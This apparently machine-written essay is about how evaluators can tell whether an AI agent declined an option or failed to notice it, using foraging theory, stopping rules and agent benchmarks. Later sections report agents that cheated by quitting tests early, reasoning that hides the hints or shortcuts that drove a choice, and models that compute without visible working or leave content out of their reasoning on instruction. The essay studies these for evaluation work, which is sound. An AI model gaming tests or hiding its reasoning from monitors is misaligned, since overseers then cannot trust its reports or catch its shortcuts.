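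The rule also justifies leaving some boxes closed. If the agent holds something worth 0.82, the evenly spread box has an 18% chance of containing something better, but the average improvement is only 0.016, less than the 0.02 deducted for opening it. The agent is therefore right to leave the box closed, even if it turns out to contain something worth 0.95.

People respond to inspection costs, but not enough. In the experiment reported in *Consumer Sequential Search*, participants looked for the best item in a fixed set, and an item they had passed over might no longer be available. They searched less when searching cost money, but compared with the optimal policy, they still searched too much in that case and too little when searching was free.

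### What a deadline changes

As a deadline approaches, the searcher has fewer chances to find something better and should settle for less, which is why the thresholds in the table above fall. The offers in that table take no time to carry out, but when options take different amounts of time, a deadline also rules out those the agent can no longer finish, however valuable.

Both effects appear in a small example. An agent finds tasks one at a time, and each search takes an hour. Half the tasks are quick, taking one hour and earning 1 point. The others are long, taking three hours and earning 20 points, with no credit for unfinished work. Far from the deadline, the agent should decline the quick tasks, because doing only long ones earns 4 points an hour. Working backwards from the deadline, as with V(k), gives the best decision for each number of hours left when the agent finds a task.

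| Hours left | Quick task (1 point) | Least a quick task must be worth | Long task (20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Decline | 2.6 | Accept |
| 5 | Decline | 4.6 | Accept |
| 4 | Decline | 10.0 | Accept |
| 3 | Accept | 0.25 | Accept |
| 2 | Accept | 0.5 | Cannot finish |
| 1 | Accept | 0 | Cannot finish |

The threshold for quick tasks rises before it falls sharply near the end. With four hours left, an agent that spends one hour on a quick task and another finding the next task will have two hours left, too few for a long task. If it declines the quick task, it has an even chance of finding a long one just in time. It should therefore be most selective at this point, an hour before it starts accepting almost anything. This rise depends on the numbers in this example, but something similar can happen whenever a few large tasks account for most of the value. An evaluator should work out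 the best policy for the tasks in the test before treating a late refusal as an error.

A deadline can also change which option to investigate. If there is time to open only one of Weitzman's two boxes, the evenly spread one is the better choice because it yields 0.48 on average, compared with 0.45 for the all-or-nothing box. The riskier box came first only because the searcher could open the other one if it failed.

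Ecologists reached similar conclusions about human hunters. *The behaviour and diet breadth of central-place foragers* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2011) models hunters in the American tropics who must decide whether to pursue each of nine species during a single hunt. They become less selective late in the hunt because few encounters remain, but they may ignore valuable prey if there isn't time to pursue it.

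The hunters also have limited ammunition, which works like a cap on an agent's tool calls. When they have few shots left, they save them for large animals they are likely to kill. Very late in the hunt, though, they take small game even with few shots left, presumably because an unused shot adds nothing to that hunt's return. An agent with both a budget and a deadline may face the same conflict, because a low budget is a reason to be more selective and a near deadline is a reason to be less so.

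These are predictions from a model. *Diet Choices of Blue Jays (Cyanocitta cristata) as a Function of Time* (Yoerg and Kamil, 1988) describes an experiment on actual choices. The ecologist J. R. Lucas had analysed how limits on foraging time should alter diet choice, and expected an animal that can anticipate the end of a feeding bout to become less selective just before it. To test this, Yoerg and Kamil had four hand-reared jays look for moths in photographs of birch and oak logs. A bird that pecked at a photograph had to wait out a handling time, and then got a piece of mealworm if the photograph contained a moth. For one kind of tree the wait stayed at 18 seconds. For the other, the researchers adjusted the wait until the bird pecked about half the time.

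The jays attacked the less profitable moths more often in the last minute of a bout than in the middle. They did so 1.28 times as often in ten-minute bouts, 1.81 times as often in twenty-minute bouts, and 1.42 times as often when the researchers repeated the twenty-minute bouts. To check that the birds were responding to the approaching end rather than to having eaten for ten minutes, Yoerg and Kamil compared the last minute of the short bouts with the tenth minute of the long ones. The difference was clear for the first set of long bouts but not for the repeat. With only four birds, the evidence supports Lucas but is not conclusive.

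The experiment could not test whether the birds would stop choosing long options as the deadline approached, because they could finish any trial that had begun before time ran out. A test for agents would need a cut-off that gives no credit for unfinished work.

The jays were also less selective at the start of a bout, attacking the poorer moths 1.7 to 2.6 times as often in the first minute as in the middle. Hunger does not easily explain this, because the birds should have been equally hungry before short and long bouts, yet they attacked the poorer moths more in the first three minutes of the long ones. Yoerg and Kamil suggest that the birds were sampling to find out how long the wait was that day. That information is more useful in a longer bout. Since a good forager may be less selective at both ends of a run, an evaluator who compares only an agent's first and last choices could miss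 the effect of the deadline.

### Estimating the rule for language-model agents

Real agents rarely know the distributions that these calculations require. Researchers can instead take completed tasks, work out where it would have been best to stop, and train a model to predict that point from the information available at the time. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for the choice of tools. An agent may have access to dozens of databases and search services, and each one it loads adds expense, takes up room in the model's input and may expose private data. Existing software can rank the tools by relevance to a task, but the ranking doesn't determine how many to load.

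The CAM-DF method starts at the top of the ranking and decides after each tool whether to stop. The payoff is 1 if the chosen set contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus λ for each unit of tool cost. Suppose there are seven tools, each with a cost of one unit, λ is 0.12, and the task requires the tools ranked first and fourth.

| Tools taken | Payoff from stopping | Best payoff from continuing | Difference |
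|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.52 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.52 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 0.52 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | +0.12 |

The sign of the difference gives the right decision, and its size is how much the wrong decision loses. Stopping one tool too soon loses 0.88 here, while taking one too many loses only 0.12, so training weights the first mistake about seven times as heavily. When the trained model decides, its only inputs are the relevance scores, the costs and how far down the list it has gone. It also has to account for more than the next tool. In this example, the second and third tools add nothing by themselves, so a rule that considered only the next tool would never reach the fourth.

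Relevance is an even poorer guide when tools differ in cost. If tools contribute independently to a task, the best set contains every tool whose value divided by its cost is at least λ. With λ at 0.12, a tool worth 0.3 that costs 1 unit belongs in the set, but a tool worth 0.6 that costs 6 units does not. A rule based on relevance alone can't include the first and exclude the second. The ratio of value to cost corresponds to profitability in the diet model, and λ corresponds to the rate an option has to beat.

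Feng and colleagues tested the method on 1,343 tasks from five collections, mainly on 67 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop. With equal tool costs and λ at 0.12, CAM-DF had an average payoff of 0.400. A simple cut-off on the relevance score averaged 0.376, and a more conventional method, which stops once it predicts with enough confidence that the tools chosen so far are sufficient, averaged 0.352. Taking the same number of tools for every task averaged at most 0.300. An oracle that knows which tools each task requires would have averaged 0.513 from the same rankings.

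Much of the benefit therefore comes from adapting the number of tools to the task, which even a simple cut-off does. CAM-DF's advantage over the conventional method grew as λ rose. In the smallest collection, which had 28 airline tasks, a cut-off on score divided by cost had the highest average, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between the methods.

In a live test on the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time with the tools CAM-DF chose and 58% with full access. It saw an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools, 37% fewer than with full access. The difference in success could easily be chance, and the test was too small to rule out some loss from restricting the tools. Removing a tool that the task required clearly cut success, from 67% to 24%.

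CAM-DF selects tools before any of them has run, so unlike Weitzman's searcher, it can't respond to what the agent finds. The agent never sees the tools CAM-DF leaves out, so their absence from the trajectory isn't evidence of the agent's own judgment.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to decide when to stop, taking each new piece of information into account. In the main experiment, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, a separate model attempts a diagnosis, and its success rate measures how useful the conversation has been so far. The researchers looked for single exchanges that raised this rate by at least 50%, then replaced each with a less useful exchange that left the rate below 30%. This produced pairs of nearly identical conversations in which the right decision is to stop in the original and continue in the altered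 copy. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the conversations, decisions and explanations.

The pairs are meant to keep the model from using conversation length as a shortcut. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said, while the untrained model rarely stopped. In the three conversations that the researchers plotted, training with the pairs made the tendency to stop rise sharply at the points where the diagnosis became easier. CaRT also led to more correct diagnoses than stopping every conversation after a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. Its advantage was smaller on 200 skin-disease cases, which were unlike those in training, and both comparison models did worse there than a fixed number of questions. A version for mathematics,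 which decides when a small model should stop reasoning and answer, improved accuracy on competition problems while using less text.

How much the written explanations contribute is less certain. Liu and colleagues asked the models to tell the original conversations from the altered ones. The model trained on pairs without explanations got 84.9% right, and the full version got 66.3%. When the researchers replaced the final layer with a simple classifier, the full version did better, at 77.4% against 64.5%. They take this as a sign that explanations help it generalise, but the comparison used about thirty test conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely.

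Neither study gives the agent a deadline. CAM-DF comes closer, because λ is one of its inputs and a developer could raise it when time is short. CaRT trains an agent to recognise when it has enough information for a diagnosis, which is not quite the same as judging whether another question is the best use of the next minute. Its training examples never vary the number of questions left or mention another patient waiting. Evaluators could adapt the pairs to test this by changing only the number of questions left. Given the same evidence, an agent that accounts for the deadline should sometimes ask another question when ten remain but make a diagnosis when only one does.

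## Did the agent decline an option or fail to notice it?

An acceptance threshold applies only to options the agent considers. If the agent never considered report 7, it can't have been too choosy about it. Evaluators therefore need to find out what the agent noticed before they score its judgment.

Counting the options an agent pursues doesn't show whether it declined the others or failed to notice them. Let n be the probability that the agent notices an option, and a the probability that it pursues an option it has noticed. The record of its actions shows only the product, n × a. An agent that notices every cosmetic bug and fixes half of them has the same rate, 0.5, as one that notices half and fixes all of those.

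The evaluator can help separate the two probabilities by planting an option of known value in the test environment, then checking the log to see whether the option appeared in the agent's input and whether the agent did anything with it. If the option is so valuable that no sensible agent would turn it down, a should be close to 1, and an agent that leaves it alone has probably failed to notice it or to recognise its value.

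### Solutions in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, researchers at two AI companies, Cohere and Poolside, planted a complete solution to the task, about the most valuable option possible. They used SWE-Bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and AppWorld (managing simulated email, calendars and other everyday apps). In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, described there as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

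A discovery meant that the solution's file name or description appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands. An interaction meant that the agent ran a command that referred to the solution, for example to open the file. The main comparison covered gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times.

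| Benchmark | Runs with a discovery | Runs with an interaction | gpt-oss-120b's success rate, without and with the planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The benchmarks are hard to compare because their instructions differed. AppWorld's prompt required agents to open the help page first, so nearly all of them saw the solution command without looking for anything unusual. Terminal-Bench's prompt told agents to investigate every file they found before starting work. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of runs, compared with 37% under this one. In more than half of the runs where it saw the file, it still disregarded the explicit instruction to look inside.

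On SWE-Bench, giving the file a clearer name did not make gpt-oss-120b more likely to interact with it. The model did so in 7% of runs when the file was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST" and in 8% when it was named "SOLUTION".

### What the agents wrote after seeing the solution

To find out why agents didn't use the solutions, the researchers used GLM-4.7 as a judge. For each run in which an agent saw the solution but never used it, the judge read the agent's reasoning and actions over the three turns after each time the solution appeared, then chose one of five categories. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them. Each cell below gives the share for gpt-oss-120b, then for GLM-4.7.

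| What the agent wrote | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0%, 75.7% | 96.8%, 98.5% | 78.3%, 99.6% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to investigate | 44.6%, 19.5% | 0.8%, 0.5% | 21.0%, 0.2% |
| Rejected it as a possible trap | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9%, 1.8% | 2.4%, 0.9% | 0.7%, 0.2% |
| Planned to look but never did | 0.6%, 3.1% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

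Only the agents that suspected a trap or preferred their own approach clearly considered the solution and declined it. These cases never exceeded 4.9% of the runs that the judge classified. If the judge's classifications are right, an evaluator who treated every untouched solution as a declined option would be wrong at least 95% of the time.

The researchers' conclusion that agents carry on as if they had never seen the solution fits the SWE-Bench runs well, but on Terminal-Bench gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the runs where it left the solution alone. In one AppWorld run, the same model copied "solution" into a list of available apps and went straight on to the phone app. It had noticed the command in some sense, but nothing it wrote suggests that it considered what the command was for.

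### What makes agents look

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b interacted with solutions more often on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it interacted with 18% of the solutions it saw at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, its interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% of all runs, partly because it came across the file more often. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

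Extra tools had the opposite effect. When the researchers added a file-editing tool to the basic command line on SWE-Bench, interaction fell for both models they tested and in both scaffolds. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other. They suspect that a dedicated editing tool triggers a learned routine of editing before looking around. But the same tool raised success on the ordinary benchmark, so an agent can be good at its assigned task and still overlook most of what surrounds it. The researchers suggest that the settings that make agents most curious also make them most successful, but this was true only of the prompts they tried, not of the tools.

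The researchers also tested a reflection message, which asked the agent whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The software inserted it the first time solution.sh appeared in a Terminal-Bench run. Interaction with the file rose from 37% to 53%, and success from 55.9% to 60.0%. When the task prompt told the agent to find and run the file, interaction reached 95% and success 81.7%, so most failures did not come from an inability to use the solution. The effect of the reflection message is harder to interpret, because a question just after an important observation is itself a hint. Sending the same message at random moments would show how much of the gain came from the timing.

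### Does silence mean that the agent never considered it?

A model's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its decision. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to study models playing games with hidden information. It reports that the beliefs recovered this way were more accurate than those the models put into words. Among the SWE-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution and left it alone, 97% contain no mention of it. The model may have noticed the solution in some of those runs without mentioning it, so 97% is an upper limit on how often it failed to notice.

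Models also omit things they are able to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases. The models may just have been following instructions, but Shin argues that the effect arises the same way in people, who miss a gorilla walking through a basketball game because someone told them to count the passes.

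Evaluators could borrow Shin's comparison by copying the conversation just after a planted option appears and asking the agent in the copy to list everything in the conversation that bears on the goal. If the list includes the option, the original agent had the information in a usable form, but it would still be unclear whether it considered the option.

A planted solution also differs from the options in a backlog because using it takes almost no time and finishes the task, whereas another bug report takes hours that the agent could spend elsewhere. Using the solution may also look like cheating. The agents probably weren't avoiding the file deliberately, since the judge found no sign that they suspected a trap and they opened it more often when they reasoned for longer. But a model with more training against shortcuts might leave the file alone out of honesty, and a test of priorities should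 not count that as inattention. It would be better to plant an urgent bug report.

It would also let evaluators move from obvious choices to ordinary ones, though this proposal is untested. Suppose the evaluator plants two versions of report 7, and the agent fixes the bug in 90% of runs when it destroys data and in 20% when it misaligns an icon. If the agent notices both versions equally often, it notices each in at least 90% of runs, so it must have noticed the icon bug and left it alone in at least 70%. That assumption may be wrong, because "destroys data" attracts more attention than "misaligned icon", so the evaluator would have to give both versions the same title and put the difference in the details.

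The age of the models is another reason for caution, as there appears to be no direct replication on the strongest current systems. The nearest later test is *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which changed something a successful agent had relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only, but kept the task solvable. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. According to a language-model judge, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok 4.20 recognised it in 80.0% but revised its approach in only 47.1%.

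The results suggest that a newer model can respond well to surprises it recognises. They are weaker evidence about optional discoveries, because a read-only folder blocks the agent's work until it finds another way, while an agent can ignore a planted option and keep working.

### Hiding details until someone opens them

Psychologists who study choice have long had the same difficulty, since a person may reject a flat without having looked at the rent. One solution is Mouselab, a computer-based method from the 1980s. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) explains that participants choose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities are hidden in a grid of cells. They click on a cell to reveal its contents, so the sequence of clicks shows which information they looked at before choosing. Eye-tracking serves a similar purpose without hiding anything. A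 later version of Mouselab, which *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) used to study planning, charges a fee for each click so that participants uncover a value only when they expect to use it.

An evaluator could hide the details of an agent's options in much the same way. The backlog page would show only a number and a short title for each report. The agent would need one tool call to see the number of users affected and another to see the estimated time to fix the bug, and each call would use up a minute. The log would then support different conclusions about a report the agent left alone, depending on which calls the agent had made.

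| Calls in the log | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | The details played no part; the agent may have judged by the title or missed the report |
| Users affected only | The agent may have rejected the report for low impact, but did not compare its value with its cost |
| Users affected and time to fix | The agent had what it needed to estimate profitability, and may have done so |

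An agent may be right to leave a report unopened. Like some of Weitzman's boxes, the report may not be worth opening, and a dull title may be enough reason to think so.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapts a game of this kind for language models. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can first reveal how many of each prize a basket holds, usually for 2 points per count. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing anything. GPT-4o mini revealed so many counts that it earned about 143 points, less than the 150 expected from choosing at random. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 163, close to the human average of 161. These models are now old, but the method can distinguish an agent that skips the comparison from one that uses too many points on it.

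The fee matters because models may open everything they can when information is free. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before a risky decision, at no charge. The models opened almost exactly the maximum each time. They also had to name their cards before reading any of them, and the software asked again if they named none. The number of cards opened is therefore almost no evidence of what a model thought worth knowing, although its choice of cards might be.

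Hiding information can also change the behaviour that an evaluator wants to measure. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions with a chemistry simulator. In one condition, the simulator's report appeared in the agent's input. In another, the agent got a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%. The GPT models mostly relied on a file they had asked the simulator to create, which gave the same results to more decimal places. In one run, GPT-5.1 read an acidity of 2.75065 in its own file and answered 2.750, but the unopened report gave the correct value, 2.751.

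The researchers isolated the effect of hiding the report by stopping 131 runs by GPT-5.2 after the first successful simulation, then continuing each one both with the report in view and with the table of contents. Accuracy averaged 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. When they told agents in full runs to answer from the report, the GPT models almost always opened it, and when those models saw the correct value, they gave the correct answer about 99% of the time. An evaluator who puts bug reports behind tool calls should therefore also run the test with everything on one page, to see how much the calls themselves change the agent's priorities.

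A logged call doesn't prove that the agent used the information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, acknowledges this limit in its own analysis. Forcing agents to read doesn't remove the problem. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes software that can reject an agent's final answer until it has opened at least one of the passages it retrieved. This may improve the answers, but a required call no longer shows that the agent was interested. Changing the hidden details between otherwise identical runs would provide better evidence. If the agent takes up report 7 when the call returns 5,000 affected users and leaves it when the call returns five, the number must have influenced its choice.

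### A consideration that nobody mentions

An agent can read every option and still overlook a reason for rejecting one. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests whether animal welfare affects an agent's choice when the customer doesn't mention it. The agent searches a catalogue of six to eight experiences and books one. In the Seville scenario, the customer asks for an authentic cultural spectacle, and the closest match is a bullfight, but the catalogue also includes a flamenco show and a cathedral rooftop tour. The benchmark has 13 scenarios, with variants that change the prices, ratings and order.

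An agent that picked at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 64.7% of runs, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. The researchers then changed the system prompt so that the agent worked for a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect. The avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average.

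Brazilek and colleagues take this to mean that the models can reason about animal welfare but do not do so by default. The size of the increase shows that most of the models could tell which options were harmful. But the random rate is a poor benchmark for an agent whose job is to match a request, because the researchers deliberately made a harmful option the best match. The new prompt also went beyond mentioning animals and described a company that passes over experiences that are bad for them, so a model that had already considered the bull and put the customer's wishes first would change its booking too.

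The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on the final purchase, and it gives an agent that buys nothing the same credit as one that books the flamenco show. The *TAC Evaluation Report* describes an earlier run in which six models had rates of 31% to 45% with their thinking modes switched off, which presumably left less written reasoning to examine. A third prompt could help by asking the agent to check how each experience treats animals, without stating a preference. If bookings changed as much as they did under the ethical brand, inattention would be the more likely explanation. If the agent checked and still booked the bullfight, it would be more likely that it had weighed the animals' welfare and decided in favour of the customer's request.

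## Can an agent be asked what it declined?

The most direct way to find out whether an agent weighed report 7 is to ask it. Evaluators can ask for a list of candidates before the agent acts, a structured record at each choice, or an explanation after the run. They can also read the reasoning the agent wrote without being asked.

| Method | What it captures | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
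| List of candidates before acting | The options the agent can name at the start | One short message | It may prompt a comparison the agent would not have made, and it misses options that turn up later |
| Decision record at each choice | Estimates and a reason, close to the moment of choice | Time and tokens at every choice | The agent may choose first and supply numbers to match |
| Questions after the run | Reasons for particular omissions | Nothing during the run | The agent knows how the run ended and may invent a reason |
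| Reading the reasoning | Whatever the agent wrote unprompted | Only the reader's time | The text may omit what drove the choice, and silence is ambiguous |

A list is least informative when all twelve reports are on one page, because the agent can copy the titles without comparing the reports. It is more useful when the options are scattered across files and messages, because the agent can then name only those it has come across.

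Unlike a person questioned afterwards, an agent may still have the whole trajectory in its input, so it can reread what it did. But the trajectory also contains the outcome. An agent that ran out of time after three fixes can say it had no time for the other nine reports, whether or not it ever compared them. Evaluators can avoid this by copying the conversation at the moment of choice and questioning the copy, which also leaves the original run undisturbed. The judgment the copy gives may still have little influence on what the original agent does. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, most agents went on using a search tool whose results their copies had called useless.

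### A record that makes a prediction

A decision record requires more than a reason. In the example below, the agent expects its other work to help about 20 users an hour. This proposed format has not been tested.

| Field | Agent's entry | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Report 7: totals overlap the footer on long invoices | Confirm that the agent had opened the report |
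| Estimated value | 40 users helped if the fix works | Compare with the number in the report's details |
| Estimated cost | 3 hours | Compare with the time that the fix takes in other runs |
| Chance of success | 60% | Compare with the success rate on similar bugs |
| Reason for declining | 8 users an hour, against about 20 from other work | Check that the figure follows from the entries above |
| Take up again if | The fix would take less than 72 minutes, or more than 100 users are affected | Change one figure and run the choice again |

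The fix has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 = 24 users and takes three hours, so its profitability is 24 / 3 = 8 users an hour. To match the other work's 20 an hour, it would have to take no more than 24 / 20 = 1.2 hours, or help 100 users instead of 40, since 0.6 × 100 / 3 = 20.

The last row is probably the most useful because it turns an explanation into a prediction. If the evaluator raises the number of affected users from 40 to 150 and the agent still leaves the report alone, either the stated reason was wrong or the agent did not act on it. If the agent takes up the report, the stated reason has passed a test that an invented one would often fail, though a single rerun would not be enough to confirm it.

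The other fields are easier to fake. An agent that has already settled on another report can write down a low value or a high cost for report 7 so that the calculation supports its choice. Honest estimates may also be inaccurate, particularly for the chance of success.

Writing records uses up time that the agent is supposed to be allocating. Suppose each entry takes a minute, and the agent writes one for every open report before each of its three fixes. It writes 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 entries, which take 14% of a four-hour run but 55% of a one-hour run. In a test of how agents behave under time pressure, writing the records would create much of the pressure. The evaluator could stop the clock while the agent writes, or ask only about the two or three options that the agent came closest to choosing.

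### What people's explanations are worth

Psychologists have argued for decades over when to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished between voicing thoughts and explaining them. People who say aloud what is already in their minds as they work should think much as they would in silence, though perhaps more slowly. Asking them to explain or justify their thoughts adds a task and can change what they think about. Reports made afterwards are most reliable when the task was short and has only just ended.

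Later experiments largely support the distinction. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's accuracy. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking tended to improve their performance.

If models resemble people in this respect, keeping a decision record will make an agent choose better, because the record requires the comparison that a hasty agent skips. That improvement is useful if the agent will also keep records in ordinary use. Otherwise the evaluator is studying a more careful agent than the one that will be used. Running the same backlog with and without records would measure the difference. If the agent fixes an urgent bug at position eleven in 85% of runs with records and 40% of runs without, the evaluator can learn little from its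 explanations about how it chooses when it keeps no record.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave a more pessimistic account in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they chose something, and instead give a reason that would plausibly lead to such a choice.

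An evaluator could run a version of this experiment by shuffling the backlog's reports between runs. An agent that always fixes whichever three are at the top, and always cites their severity, is probably choosing by position without reporting it, as the shoppers did. The two accounts are compatible, because Ericsson and Simon trusted what people said they were attending to, while Nisbett and Wilson mainly doubted what people said about causes. "I looked at report 7 before report 3" is therefore safer to rely on than "I left report 7 because few users needed it".

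### Rewarding a provisional choice

The economists Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found a way to track people's search without asking for their reasons. In the experiment in *Search and Satisficing*, each option was a sum written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and its answer was the amount of money it paid. Participants saw 10, 20 or 40 options, and could select one and change their selection as often as they liked within two minutes. They were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment, which they did not know in advance, so it was in their interest to select the best option found so far and switch as soon as they found a better one.

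Caplin, Dean and Martin concluded from the sequence of selections that most participants examined options one after another and stopped at the first one that was good enough, which fits Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. What counted as good enough varied with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums.

This could work for agents if the score depended on the report selected at a random moment. Suppose an agent opens one report a minute for twelve minutes. The first is a duplicate worth nothing, and the agent finds reports worth 30, 45 and 80 points in minutes 2, 5 and 9. If it selects each better report as it finds it, its selection is worth 0 points for one minute, 30 for three, 45 for four and 80 for four, an average of 49.2. If it waits until the last minute to select the best report, the average is only 6.7. The agent would need to know this rule, because a model that expects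 a score only for its final answer has no reason to keep its selection up to date.

A switch from report 2 to report 5 is good evidence that the agent compared them and preferred report 5. The method reveals less about a report the agent opened but never selected, since the agent may have rejected it or may not have thought about it at all. The random moment also changes the problem slightly, because discoveries late in the run are less likely to count, which gives agents a reason to start with reports that are quick to assess. An evaluator could avoid this by copying the conversation after each step and asking the copy which report it would start on now, but the copy would lack the incentive to answer carefully.

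### When written reasoning omits the reason

The reasoning an agent writes unprompted resembles thinking aloud, except that the model's later text depends on it. A comparison written before a choice can therefore influence that choice. But the model also computes things it never writes down.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four. The article's Japanese version, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), reports that DeepSeek's R1 model mentioned it 39% of the time. It also reports that when Claude's reasoning omitted the hint, it was about 1.4 times as long on average and often went through the possible answers one by one, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a careful comparison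 of options.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on agents that cheated by quitting tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the agents' actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. An evaluator can therefore learn more from a mention of report 7 than from the lack of one. If the agent wrote that the fix would take too long, it had at least considered the time, though it may have declined for another reason.

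Training can weaken this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

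In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

If a developer rewarded thoughtful decision records, the model could learn to write that it had compared all twelve reports, when it might still be starting at the top of the list. Evaluators should therefore keep the records they rely on out of the training reward. A developer who wants to train agents to set better priorities would be safer rewarding their choices than their records.

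Newer models may also need to write out less of their working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. It puts the limit for models the institute had tested earlier at about six minutes.

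A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out the steps can probably also compare a dozen short bug reports without mentioning them, though mathematics problems differ from backlogs and the times are only estimates of difficulty. If such a model's log never mentions report 7, that is weaker evidence that the agent overlooked it than the same omission would have been in a log from a 2025 model.

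The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it does not measure how often models omit things without being told to. Cheng reports that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's do. Changes in how models are built could further reduce the amount of written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on plans for OpenAI's Astra to use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence.

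### How much a menu of answers changes the answers

Free-text explanations are hard to compare, so an evaluator may prefer to offer a menu of reasons: too costly, too little value, too risky, unavailable. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested how much such menus matter by giving eight models 400 short records of agents at work and asking what, if anything, had gone wrong. In one condition, the prompt listed the possible failures, such as using the wrong tool or missing a constraint. In the other, the models described the failure in their own words, and software matched each description to a label on the same list.

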